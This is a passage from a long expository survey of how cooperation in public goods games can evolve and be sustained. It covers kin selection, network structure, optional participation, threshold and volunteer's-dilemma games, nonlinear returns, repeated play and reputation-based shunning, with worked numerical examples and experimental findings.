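Kinship is the most familiar source of assortment. A gene that makes people help their siblings can spread even if helpers have fewer children as a result, because a sibling has a one in two chance of having inherited the same gene. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that such a gene spreads if the relative's gain in offspring, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss.

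Rusch (2015), in *Ancestral kinship patterns substantially reduce the negative effect of increasing group size*, applies Hamilton's reasoning to the linear game and gets the assortment condition with average relatedness in place of ρ. If *m* is 0.4, four full siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, would break even.

Rusch then estimated how high *m* would have to be in groups like those our ancestors lived in. Using counts of how many siblings and children people live with in 32 hunter-gatherer societies, he found that contributing could spread once *m* exceeded about 0.6, instead of the 1 required among unrelated people. A second data set also counts more distant relatives and covers 58 societies, including some that live by small-scale farming. The average threshold there was 0.42, with 0.49 for the hunter-gatherers and 0.31 for the farmers. Across the 61 societies in the two sets combined,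 each additional group member raised the multiplier needed by about 0.18, compared with 1 among unrelated people.

These reductions are large, but the requirement is still hard to meet. In a band of 82, the largest in the first data set, a contribution would have to produce total benefits of about 30 times its cost. Defence against a raid might produce that much, but many shared tasks presumably would not.

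Rusch also acknowledges that his model leaves out competition between relatives. If a valley can feed only so many people, helping one cousin raise a child may mean that another cousin's child doesn't survive, which cancels the genetic benefit. To avoid this, he needs a further assumption, such as competition between groups or an ability to direct help to closer kin.

Kinship can't directly explain why students contribute to a fund they share with strangers. Rusch suggests that people have inherited intuitions that worked among relatives. He infers that contributions should depend more on *m* than on group size, and should also respond to signs of kinship. He cites an experiment in which people gave more in a one-off four-player game when the others' faces resembled their own. But Struwe and colleagues found that doubling *m* made no difference in a one-off game, which fits badly with his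 prediction about *m*.

### Neighbours on a network

Assortment can also arise without families. If people interact only with their neighbours and also copy them, contributors will tend to have other contributors as neighbours. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (Su, Zhou and Wang, 2019) restates a rule for two-player games in which one person bears a cost to benefit another. Selection favours cooperation in these games if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds the number of neighbours each person has. If everyone has four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

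In the usual network version of the public goods game, each person hosts one game for themselves and their neighbours, and also plays in every game that a neighbour hosts. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) derives the multiplier above which selection favours contributors on any such network. On a large square grid with groups of nine, this threshold can be as low as 5.79. Contributing on this grid is a personal loss until the multiplier reaches 9, so it can spread even when it leaves the contributor worse off.

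In this work, selection "favours" contributing if a single contributor is more likely to be eventually copied by everyone than it would be if payoffs had no effect. In a population of 100, that means any chance above 1%, so most lone contributors may still disappear. The calculation is exact only under weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom.

Some of the most favourable networks don't require much sacrifice. Wang and Su highlight the star, in which many people each have a single link to one central hub. In a large star, contributors only need a multiplier above 4. An outer member plays in just two games, one with the hub alone and one with everybody. Contributing to both costs 2 tokens and returns half the multiplier from the small game and almost nothing from the large one. So at any multiplier above 4, an outer member profits from contributing even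 if nobody else does.

Whether contributing spreads depends as much on how people copy each other as on the network. Wang and Su compare several copying rules. Under pairwise comparison, a person looks at one random neighbour and is more likely to copy them if that neighbour earns more. Under the death-birth rule, a person ignores their own earnings and picks a neighbour to copy, favouring those who earn most. On a large network of triangles that all share one corner, contributing spreads if the multiplier is above 5.25 under pairwise comparison, but it only has to be above 3.375 under death-birth.

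By the same calculation as for the star, an outer member of this network profits from contributing once the multiplier passes 4.5. Contributing spreads under death-birth while it is still a loss to outer members, but under pairwise comparison selection does not favour it until well after it has become profitable. This is because pairwise comparison makes contributors compete with the neighbours they have just helped, the same problem as in the kinship model. Under death-birth, they compete mostly with people two steps away.

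People also differ in how many connections they have. In a scale-free network, most people have a few links and a handful, called hubs, have very many. Researchers found that such networks could greatly increase cooperation, probably because of how people copy hubs. When neighbours copy a hub that contributes, the hub's games become more productive, so it earns more and more people copy it. A free-riding hub earns less once its neighbours copy it, because fewer people contribute to its games, and it then loses its influence.

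The size of this effect depends on what contributing costs a hub. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) describes contributors who either put a fixed amount into every game or divide one fixed amount among all their games. According to the review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), dividing one amount strongly boosts cooperation on scale-free networks, while putting a fixed amount into every game boosts it less. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007) finds that a charge for taking part in two-player games, which falls hardest on hubs, removes the advantage of unequal networks.

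Wang and Su average each person's earnings across games instead of adding them up, which removes the hubs' built-in advantage. Using pairwise comparison, they found that making connections more unequal helped contributors slightly at first and then hurt them. It is therefore hard to say that unequal connections promote cooperation in general, though they do in models where well-connected people can earn a lot and give up little by contributing.

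A more basic difficulty is that a list of who knows whom doesn't show who shares a public good. If Ann and Carl both know Bea but not each other, the usual model puts all three in one group, whether or not they share a good. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026) regard this as a fundamental limitation and specify the groups directly instead.

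### The option to stay out

Hauert and colleagues showed that contributors can persist even when groups form at random and everyone is anonymous, if people have a third strategy, abstaining. Abstainers get a small fixed income σ, which is more than each member of a group of free riders would get but less than each member of a group of contributors would get. From time to time, *N* randomly chosen people are invited to play, and the abstainers among them decline. Anyone left without partners also gets σ.

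The three strategies then displace one another in a cycle:

1. When most people contribute, free riders earn the most, so they spread.
2. When most people free ride, the fund is nearly empty. Abstainers earn more than those who take part, so abstaining spreads.
3. When most people abstain, the few who take part find themselves in small groups. In a group of two with a multiplier of 3, each token contributed returns 1.5 to the person who gave it. Contributing pays, so contributors spread, groups grow, and the cycle begins again.

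The third step needs a multiplier *r* above 2. In the smallest possible group, which has two members, a contributor gets back *r*/2 per token. If *r* is 2 or less, contributors don't profit from their own tokens even there, and the population spends nearly all its time abstaining, with brief bursts of cooperation. *The Calculus of Selfishness* (Sigmund, 2010) proves that for *r* above 2 (and below *N*) there is exactly one share of abstainers above which contributors earn more than free riders. With *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1, its formula gives a share of about 46%. The population circles around a mixture of 46% abstainers, 27% contributors and 27% free riders.

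Groups larger than *r* can still form in this phase, and players in them lose by contributing. Contributors do better on average, though, because of Simpson's paradox, as in the example with two groups of ten.

The cycle keeps cooperation from dying out, but it leaves no one better off on average. Sigmund shows that over a full cycle all three strategies earn an average of σ, which is what everyone would have had without the game. A more productive fund also lowers contributors' average share of those who take part. That share is σ/(*r* − 1), so with σ at 1, raising *r* from 3 to 4 lowers it from a half to a third.

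The mechanism also depends on contributors getting back a share of what they contribute. Sigmund examines a version in which each contribution goes only to the other members. In that version, shrinking the group never makes contributing profitable, and the population always returns to abstaining, however high the multiplier.

Hauert and colleagues describe their results as extremely robust, and contributors do survive under many different assumptions, but the pattern of survival varies. If people switch to whatever strategy is currently best, instead of copying others, the swings die down and the population settles into a stable mixture. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), where simulated players learn from the rewards of their own past choices, free riders nearly disappear, leaving contributors and abstainers in about equal numbers.

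On a grid, people play with their neighbours and sometimes copy those who earn more. Contributors there need a multiplier of about 3.9 if everyone must play, but only 2 if people can abstain and σ is 1. If people always copy their most successful neighbour, the multiplier needed when everyone must play drops to about 3. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, conclude that on a grid the option to abstain stops free riders from taking over but cannot stabilise cooperation. The same is true in the random groups, where contributors can spread from very small numbers but never stay in the majority.

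Experiments give this model some support. EvoLudo's tutorial *Volunteering in Public Goods games* reports that Semmann and colleagues confirmed the predicted oscillations with human players in 2003. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) describes a later experiment in which 90 students at Wenzhou University played repeatedly in groups of five. All three strategies persisted. Persistence is weaker evidence for the model than a cycle, because the strategies would also persist if some students preferred not to play.

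### What people do on networks

Perc and colleagues admit that research on public goods games in structured populations relates to particular experiments "very indirectly, if at all". Its purpose is to find out which mechanisms could work. Most human experiments on networks have used the Prisoner's Dilemma, but usually each player makes one choice that applies to all neighbours, which brings the game close to a public goods game. A player therefore can't stop helping a free rider without also ceasing to help the neighbours who cooperate.

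*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analyses two very large experiments of this kind. In one, 625 people each had four neighbours on a grid. In the other, some people had many more neighbours than others. In both, cooperation started at about 60% and fell to about 35%. Models in which hubs promote cooperation would predict a difference between the two.

The likely explanation is that people don't change their behaviour as the models assume. In an earlier grid experiment, Grujić and colleagues identified "moody" conditional cooperators. After cooperating, these players are more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours also cooperated, but after defecting they don't respond to their neighbours in this way. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of moody players, steady cooperators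 and steady defectors, and found the same level of cooperation on a network as when everyone met at random.

This is evidence against using imitation on networks to explain how people come to cooperate within an experiment. It is weaker evidence against the same models as explanations of genetic evolution, where strategies spread without copying because the individuals who use them have more children. The simulations that Perc and colleagues describe run for between ten thousand and a million rounds of updating, more than any laboratory session could. Low cooperation in an experiment also doesn't always contradict the models, because they predict cooperation only when its benefits are large enough.

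*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) notes that cooperation on fixed networks increases when people can decide separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour, because they can then reward those who cooperate and stop cooperating with those who don't. This isn't possible in a public goods game, where a contribution benefits every member of the group.

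## Public goods that need a minimum number of contributors

In the linear game, every contribution adds the same amount to the benefit. Many real goods don't work like this. Some provide no benefit until contributions reach a threshold. A half-built flood wall doesn't keep out the water, and two hunters may have no chance against an animal that five could kill. Other goods have diminishing returns, as when the first few lookouts spot nearly every predator and further ones add little. Others have economies of scale, where each contribution adds more than the one before. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, review public goods in biology and report that they know of no linear ones outside experiments.

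When returns are not linear, some contributions can earn the contributor more than they cost, so free riding is not always the better choice.

### When one contribution decides the outcome

In a threshold game, all *n* members of a group receive a benefit *b* if at least *k* of them contribute, and nothing otherwise. Each contributor pays a cost *c*, which is less than *b*, and gets no refund if the group falls short.

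If fewer than *k* − 1 of the others contribute, one more contribution cannot produce the good, and the contributor loses *c*. If *k* or more of the others contribute, the good appears anyway, and the contributor again loses *c*. Only when exactly *k* − 1 of the others contribute does one person's choice decide the outcome, and that person then gains *b* − *c*. So contributing pays on average if

*b* × probability that exactly *k* − 1 of the others contribute > *c*

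Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, use the binomial formula for this probability. If a fraction *p* of a large population contributes and groups form at random, it is

(number of ways to choose *k* − 1 people from *n* − 1) × *p*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*)

Suppose a group has five members and needs three contributors. The good is worth 10 tokens to each member, and contributing costs 2. A member's contribution makes the difference only if exactly two of the other four contribute. If each of them contributes independently with probability *p*, the probability of this is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², because there are six ways to choose two people from four. The member gains on average by contributing only if this probability exceeds 2/10, or 0.2.

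| Share of the population contributing | Chance that exactly two of the other four contribute | Average gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | −1.5 tokens |
| 24% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | +1.75 tokens |
| 76% | 20% | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | −1.5 tokens |

If fewer than about 24% of people contribute, most contributions are wasted on groups that fail, and under the replicator equation contributors die out. Between 24% and 76%, contributors earn more than free riders and spread. Above 76%, most groups would succeed without any given contributor, so free riders spread until the share of contributors falls back to 76%. The population therefore ends up either with no contributors or with about three for every free rider.

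In the mixed population, 91% of groups get the good, and contributors and free riders both earn about 7.5 tokens on average. They would earn 8 if everyone contributed, and an average of 8.8 if every group had exactly three contributors. Earnings fall below 8.8 because some groups don't get the good and about 65% have four or five contributors when three are enough.

Contributors and free riders also can't coexist if contributing costs too much. The chance that one player's contribution is decisive is never more than 37.5%, so if contributing costs more than 3.75 tokens, free riders take over from any starting point.

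Reaching the minimum is harder in larger groups. Nöldeke and Peña prove that if *k* stays fixed above 1 while the group grows, the share of contributors, the average payoff and the chance of success all fall in the best equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy. With *k* still at 3 and the same cost, very large groups have about 3.3 contributors on average and succeed 64% of the time. With *k* at 6, the equilibrium in which everyone contributes with the same positive probability exists only in groups of up to 22.

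Other goods need nearly everyone to contribute. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, give the example of a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored its security rules. If the group grows while the number of people who can safely shirk stays fixed, the share of contributors in the stable mixture rises towards 100%, but the range of starting shares that leads there shrinks to nothing. The group of five above still gets the good with two shirkers, and contributing spreads from any share above 24%. If a group of 100 also gets the good with at most two shirkers, contributing spreads only when about 97% of the population already contributes.

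### When one volunteer is enough

If *k* is 1, the threshold game becomes the volunteer's dilemma. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) uses this game to describe the "diffusion of responsibility" among bystanders. Everyone wants somebody to call an ambulance, but each would rather that someone else did it. Neither choice is dominant, because calling is the better choice only for someone who expects nobody else to call.

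A volunteer is decisive only if all the others hold back, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Setting this equal to *c*/*b* gives the equilibrium in which everyone volunteers with the same probability:

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

With a benefit of 10 tokens and a cost of 2, this gives the following results.

| Group size | Chance that each person volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
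|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

The good is less likely to be provided as the group grows, even though more people could provide it. The chance that nobody volunteers rises toward *c*/*b*, so it never exceeds 20% here. Each person earns 8 tokens on average in a group of any size, which is no more than they could guarantee by always volunteering. Unlike games with a higher threshold, the volunteer's dilemma has no starting problem, because a lone volunteer pays 2 tokens and receives 10.

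People don't follow this equilibrium closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had participants play once, in groups of 3 to about 100, with two costs of volunteering. In theory, a higher cost should reduce volunteering at every group size, but it did so only in the smallest groups. Volunteering also didn't fall steadily as groups grew.

### Returns that rise or fall gradually

Thresholds are an extreme case, since few goods go from useless to complete with one contribution. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, study a gentler departure from the linear game. Their multiplier is *r*₁ when one person contributes and changes in equal steps until it reaches *r*ₙ when everybody does. If the two are equal, this is the linear game. Otherwise contributors and free riders earn the same when the share of contributors is

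*p* = (*n* − *r*₁) / (2(*r*ₙ − *r*₁))

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. Suppose five people can each contribute one token and the multiplier falls from 6 to 3. A lone contributor gets back 6/5, or 1.2 tokens, so contributors can spread from very small numbers, but they stop at about 17% of the population. If the multiplier instead rises from 2 to 4, a lone contributor gets back only 0.4. The fifth contributor, however, raises the fund from 14 tokens to 20 and gets back 1.2. Contributors then take over if they start above 75% and die out if they start below it. Diminishing returns thus help cooperation to emerge, while economies of scale can keep it stable once it is common.

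Archetti and Scheuring use a single S-shaped curve, relating the benefit to the number of contributors, to cover both cases and the threshold game. A very steep curve gives the threshold game, and an almost flat one gives the linear game. Over most of the range between them, contributors and free riders can coexist if the cost of contributing is low enough, and the steepness of the curve has little effect on their proportions. The groups form at random and play only once, so neither assortment nor punishment is involved. Contributors persist because, when their share falls from a high level, each remaining one is more likely to be decisive. Archetti and Scheuring conclude that biologists have spent too much effort looking for assortment to explain cooperation that may occur without it.

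Most of the evidence in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons* (Archetti, Scheuring and Yu, 2020) comes from cells. Some yeast cells release an enzyme that digests sucrose outside the cell, and about 99% of the sugar this produces drifts away to other cells. The producers grow more slowly than the cells that live off them, but both types persist, and the colony grows fastest when it contains some of each. The evidence from larger animals is less complete. Researchers have measured how a wolf pack's chance of killing an elk changes with the number of hunters, but not the cost of hunting to each wolf. Archetti and colleagues calculate that hunters and free riders could coexist if that cost is below about a fifth of the value of a successful hunt.

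Archetti and colleagues also mention elections and herd immunity as human public goods with thresholds. A threshold alone doesn't make it likely that contributors and free riders will coexist, because contributors must also have a reasonable chance of being decisive, meaning that the threshold would be missed without them. If at least 500,000 of a million people must act, each person's chance of being decisive is at most about 1 in 1,250, so the benefit to each must be more than about 1,250 times the cost of contributing. Archetti and colleagues accept that where contributing is very costly, cooperation may still require assortment, in which contributors interact mostly with each other. Their example is sterile worker insects, which give up reproduction in enormous colonies.

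Coexistence also requires the population to contain many separate groups. Contributors can earn as much as free riders on average only because more of them are in successful groups, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. Hauert and McAvoy point out that this advantage disappears if the whole population forms a single group. A decisive contributor then benefits everyone equally and still earns less than the free riders, so people who copy higher earners will copy the free riders.

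*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which the multiplier can change in any way with the number of contributors. It assumes weak selection in a finite population where people rarely try a new strategy at random. It proves that selection then favours contributing if the multiplier at full contribution is greater than *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*), where *N* is the population size, regardless of the multiplier at lower levels of contribution.

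This result is consistent with thresholds being important, because it concerns a different question. Under these assumptions, the population nearly always consists entirely of contributors or entirely of free riders, and selection "favours" contributing if the population spends more than half its time in the all-contributor state. The calculation gives equal weight to each step from no contributors to a full group, so only the total rise in the benefit matters. In a population of 100 with groups of five, the multiplier must exceed 5.2 for selection to favour contributing. The threshold game above falls just short. When everyone contributes, each player contributes 2 tokens and receives 10, a multiplier of 5. With stronger selection, however, Hauert and McAvoy find that a mixed population can last for an extremely long time.

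### Reaching the threshold

Nonlinear returns can explain why contributors persist, but when *k* is above 1 they don't explain how contribution begins. In the group of five, a lone contributor among free riders always loses 2 tokens, however valuable the good is. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a shared defence, such as a disease surveillance network, that works only once enough members contribute. A more effective defence can persist once it is common, but the added effectiveness doesn't benefit the first contributor.

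One solution is to refund contributors if the group falls short, as many crowdfunding sites do. Nöldeke and Peña describe a version of the threshold game with this rule. In the example above, refunds lead the share of people who contribute to settle at about 77%, whatever share it starts from. But the incentive is tiny at first. When 1% of people contribute, a person gains only about 0.005 tokens on average by contributing.

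The first contributors may also find partners who already give something. Some people in the strategy-method experiments raise their contributions as others give more, but cut them once the others pass a certain level. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, call this the hump-shaped strategy and find that it can help unconditional contributors survive. In their model, a group of only hump-shaped players never passes the threshold, but adding one unconditional contributor always takes the group past it. Their simulated populations began with only free riders. In groups of 12 with a fairly steep benefit curve, the populations ended up with about 56% hump-shaped players and 23% unconditional contributors. In groups of 16, free riders were the most common type and cooperation fell to about 5%. The model places both the threshold and the peak of the hump at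 about half of full contribution, and may work less well when they are far apart.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people can reach a threshold in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund each round. If the group collected €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If the group fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the treatment.

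| Risk of losing the remaining money | Expected earnings if nobody gives | Earnings if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% are not surprising, because players could expect to earn more by giving nothing. At 50%, giving nothing and meeting the target were worth the same on average. Only at 90% did missing the target clearly harm the players, and half the groups still missed it. Free riding was not a dominant strategy at 90%. If the other five each gave €20, a player who gave nothing would cause the group to fail and could expect to keep €4 instead of €20. But a player who expected the group to fail anyway would do better to stop paying.

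*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better in a similar game when players could share how they felt and what they expected. Communication had no effect on the committed free riders, but it made cooperative players more willing to keep contributing after the group had fallen behind.

Players in Milinski's experiment knew the target. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that cooperation collapses when the target is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180. Once the fund is within that range, each additional euro raises the chance of success by 1/120. If players have a 90% risk of losing their remaining money when the group misses the target, that increase is worth about 22 cents to a player with €30 left and €1.35 to six such players together. Contributing the euro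 therefore benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off, as in the linear game.

### Choosing who contributes

Even a group that knows it can reach the threshold has to settle who will contribute. In the example with five members, any three of them could provide the good, which gives ten possible sets of contributors. Each set is a Nash equilibrium. If one of the three stopped, the good would disappear, and if a fourth joined in, the extra 2 tokens would be wasted. These arrangements are also the most efficient, but contributors earn 8 tokens and free riders earn 10, so each member would prefer that others contribute. When members have no way to assign roles, they end up in the mixed equilibrium, where each contributes with a probability of 76% and expects to earn 7.5 tokens, compared with an average of 8.8 if they could coordinate.

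Equal sharing is an obvious solution in Milinski's game because everyone starts with the same amount and can give half. It is less obvious when players start with different amounts. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version in which players started with between €20 and €60, so an equal payment of €20 would take everything from the poorest player and a third from the richest. The researchers found that players divided the effort unfairly, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports that poorer players contributed disproportionately.

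## Repeated play and reputation

In the linear game no single contribution is decisive, but repetition can change that. If group members contribute only as long as everyone else does, one refusal ends the cooperation, so a selfish player has to weigh the immediate gain from free riding against the later loss of the others' contributions.

Several game theorists discovered a general version of this argument in the early 1950s. It became known as the folk theorem because nobody knew whom to credit. Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022), in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, list three conditions: players care enough about the future, they know enough about what the others have done, and they don't know when the game will end. The economist Ken Binmore writes in *Economic Man—or Straw Man?* that any outcome the players might agree to in an enforceable contract is then available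 as a Nash equilibrium, and they need no outside authority to enforce it.

The behaviour that sustains such an equilibrium is weak reciprocity, which means returning good for good and harm for harm where this pays in the long run. (Strong reciprocity, by contrast, involves cooperating and punishing even at a lasting net cost.)

### How much the future must matter

Suppose all *n* players contribute everything in each round, and all stop for good once anyone holds back. For each token of endowment, a player earns *r* per round while cooperation lasts. A player who holds back keeps the token and receives *m* from each of the other *n* − 1 players, for a total of 1 + *r* − *m*. From then on, everyone earns 1 per round. Free riding therefore gains 1 − *m* once and loses *r* − 1 in every later round.

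Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the game may stop. The round after next has a weight of δ², and so on, so all later rounds together have a weight of δ/(1 − δ). Contributing pays if

(*r* − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − *m*

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (1 − *m*)/(*r* − *m*)

In the game with four players and 20 tokens each, a free rider earns 44 tokens instead of 32 in the first round, but only 20 instead of 32 in each later round, because the others stop contributing. The free rider gains 12 tokens once and then loses 12 per round, so δ must be at least 0.5 to deter free riding. For a perfectly patient player, that means at least an even chance of another round after each one. The threat to stop contributing is believable because once the others give nothing, giving nothing is each player's best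 choice.

If *r* stays at 1.6, group size makes little difference to this condition. A group of a thousand needs a δ of about 0.62, and no group needs more than 0.625. If *m* stays at 0.4 instead, the required δ falls as the group grows. With 40 players it is only 0.04, because a free rider stands to lose the contributions of 39 other people. Klumpp (2010), in *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good*, uses this to explain why larger groups sometimes contribute more.

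Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players but chose payoffs that kept the minimum δ the same. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. Even when everyone is patient, a player has little reason to contribute if they expect someone else not to.

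The argument also fails if everybody knows which round is the last. There is no future cooperation to lose in that round, so selfish players give nothing. They then have nothing to lose in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Klumpp shows that a small departure from selfishness is enough to sustain cooperation for most of the game. If players get a slight satisfaction from contributing alongside others, a one-round game has a second equilibrium in which they contribute a small amount. In a long enough game, the threat of returning to zero contributions can then sustain large contributions until near the end.

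This account fits two findings that are hard to explain by learning. Isaac and colleagues compared games of 10, 40 and 60 rounds, and contributions stayed high for more rounds in the longer games. Contributions also jump after a restart, which fits because players can begin the same equilibrium again. But contributions also declined in Burton-Chellew and West's black-box experiment, where players didn't know they were in a group and so can't have been calculating how many rounds of punishment remained.

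### Accidents in large groups

Real people sometimes fail to contribute because they forget, fall ill or run short of money. Suppose this happens to each player in 1% of rounds. The table shows the effect on groups of different sizes when *r* is 1.6.

| Group size | Minimum δ if nobody makes mistakes | Chance of a round without a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 37% |
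| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.004% |

If each player independently has a 1% chance of failing to contribute in any round, four players can expect their first lapse after about 25 rounds, but a thousand players will almost certainly have one in the first round. If a single lapse ends cooperation, the threat of ending it no longer deters free riding in the larger group, because people who expect cooperation to collapse anyway have nothing to gain by contributing.

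The group could allow for accidents, but free riders could take advantage of the same allowance. Suppose the thousand players stop contributing only if more than 20 of them fail to contribute in one round, which would happen by accident about once in 670 rounds. A deliberate free rider would cause the group to stop only if exactly 20 others failed to contribute, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening. This risk would outweigh the gain from one round of free riding only if more than 900 rounds of future cooperation were at stake, but accidents would end cooperation after about 670 rounds on average.

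Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found a related problem in 1988, in an evolutionary model of reciprocity in sizable groups. Powers and Lehmann explain the result in *When is bigger better?* (2016). The strategies in such models have the form "contribute if at least *x* of the others did so last time". When groups form at random, the only stable strategy is the strictest, which requires all the others to have contributed, because a looser rule allows free riding. But the strict rule can hardly spread, since it works only in groups where everyone follows it. If 10% of the population follow it, a follower's chance of being grouped only with other followers is one in 1,000 in a group of four and one in a billion in a group of ten.

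Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) revised Boyd's earlier model in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*. Shared ancestry produces clusters, so a contributor with one contributing relative in the band is likely to have several. In their model, people live in bands within larger groups that share a language. In bands of ten, a tolerant strategy that keeps contributing if at least three members did so can spread from very small numbers if relatedness is at the high end of the available estimates, but it ends up as a minority among free riders. A strategy that requires eight contributors is very unlikely to spread. In bands of 40, even the tolerant strategy needs an enormous number of rounds to spread when relatedness is low. Boyd and colleagues conclude that punishing people who don't contribute explains the high levels of cooperation in human groups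 better than withholding contributions does.

All these strategies switch between contributing and giving nothing. In a talk, *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Masanori Takezawa called Boyd and Richerson's conclusion premature, because the results change significantly if people adjust their contributions gradually to the group's average. A gradual response copes with accidents, since one lapse causes only a small drop, but it works less well in large groups. If a thousand people match the average of the others and one of them withholds a token for a single round, each person soon gives about a thousandth of a token less. Everyone, including the free rider, then earns about 0.0006 tokens less per round. The free rider gained nearly a whole token, so it would take more than 1,600 rounds of these losses to cancel the gain.

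### Refusing help to free riders

Another drawback of withholding contributions, even in small groups, is that it can't be aimed at one player. In the four-player example with one free rider, the other three can cut that player's earnings from 44 tokens to 20 by giving nothing, but their own earnings also fall, from 24 to 20. If only one of them stops giving, the other two may mistake the protest for more free riding. In *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016) attribute the poor record of reciprocal strategies in public goods experiments to this failure to coordinate, and note that the same strategies often succeed in two-person games.

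People who share a public good usually deal with one another in other ways. They lend tools, mind each other's children and do other favours, and they can refuse these to a free rider without hurting the contributors. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and are helped in return by third parties instead of by the person they helped.

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, tested the idea with 114 students in Hamburg, who played in groups of six. In the public goods rounds, each student could contribute 2.50 German marks to a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided among all six. In the helping rounds, a student could give up 2.50 marks so that another received 4. The recipient could never return the favour directly. Everyone played under a pseudonym, and a screen showed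 each potential recipient's record in both games.

Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds. Their contributions to the pool started high and did not decline significantly. Nine other groups played eight public goods rounds first, and their contributions fell, as they usually do. In the alternating groups, students who had just refused to contribute to the pool were significantly more likely to be refused help in the next round. Anyone who refused to help them kept the 2.50 marks that helping would have cost.

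All the groups then played four more public goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of them that no more helping rounds would follow, and contributions in those groups fell. In the other groups, where a helping round might still come, contributions held up. Each comparison involved only nine or ten groups, but the differences were statistically significant. They suggest that many students were protecting their reputations because they stood to gain from it. *Human Cooperative Behavior* (Semmann, 2003) also describes later experiments in which players immediately contributed less in rounds that could not affect their reputation.

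A good reputation doesn't always repay what it costs. Semmann also reports an experiment in which students playing a helping game could donate to the children's charity UNICEF. Donors received more help from the other players, but planted players who always donated got back only about a third of their donations this way. They also received more votes when the students elected a representative, so the reputation may have had value outside the game.

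### Why shunning can last but not begin

Panchanathan and Boyd, in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), combine the two games in an evolutionary model. Second-order free riders contribute but leave the punishment of free riders to others. In the model, each member of a group first decides whether to contribute to a public good at a net cost *C*. In each later period, one random member needs help, and every other member can give that person a benefit *b* at a cost *c*. Another period follows with probability *w*. "Shunners" contribute and then help everyone in good standing. A person who didn't contribute is in bad standing for life, but someone who contributed and then failed to help a deserving person can regain good standing by helping later.

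Leaving accidents aside, a population of shunners can keep out people who neither contribute nor help if

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *C*

The left-hand side is the total value of mutual aid to one member. In a group of 100 with *b* at 2, *c* at 1 and *w* at 0.95, mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average and is worth 19.8 to each member, which is enough to support a contribution that costs 5.

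A few accidents give shunners an advantage over people who contribute but help everybody. Those people lose *c* each time they help someone who has lapsed, while shunners can refuse without harming their reputations.

Shunning can sustain contributions to a public good as long as each person loses less by contributing than by being excluded from mutual aid. This condition doesn't depend on how much the public good benefits the group, so shunning can also sustain a custom that leaves the group worse off.

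Shunning is also hard to establish. Suppose everyone already practises mutual aid but nobody links it to the public good. The first shunners contribute, see that their neighbours haven't, and refuse to help them. The neighbours see no reason for the refusal, so they stop helping the shunners. Some assortment, meaning that shunners are grouped together more often than chance would predict, doesn't solve this. A longer period of mutual aid makes the problem worse, because the shunners have more help to lose. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that competition between groups, or imitation of more successful ones, could allow shunning to spread.

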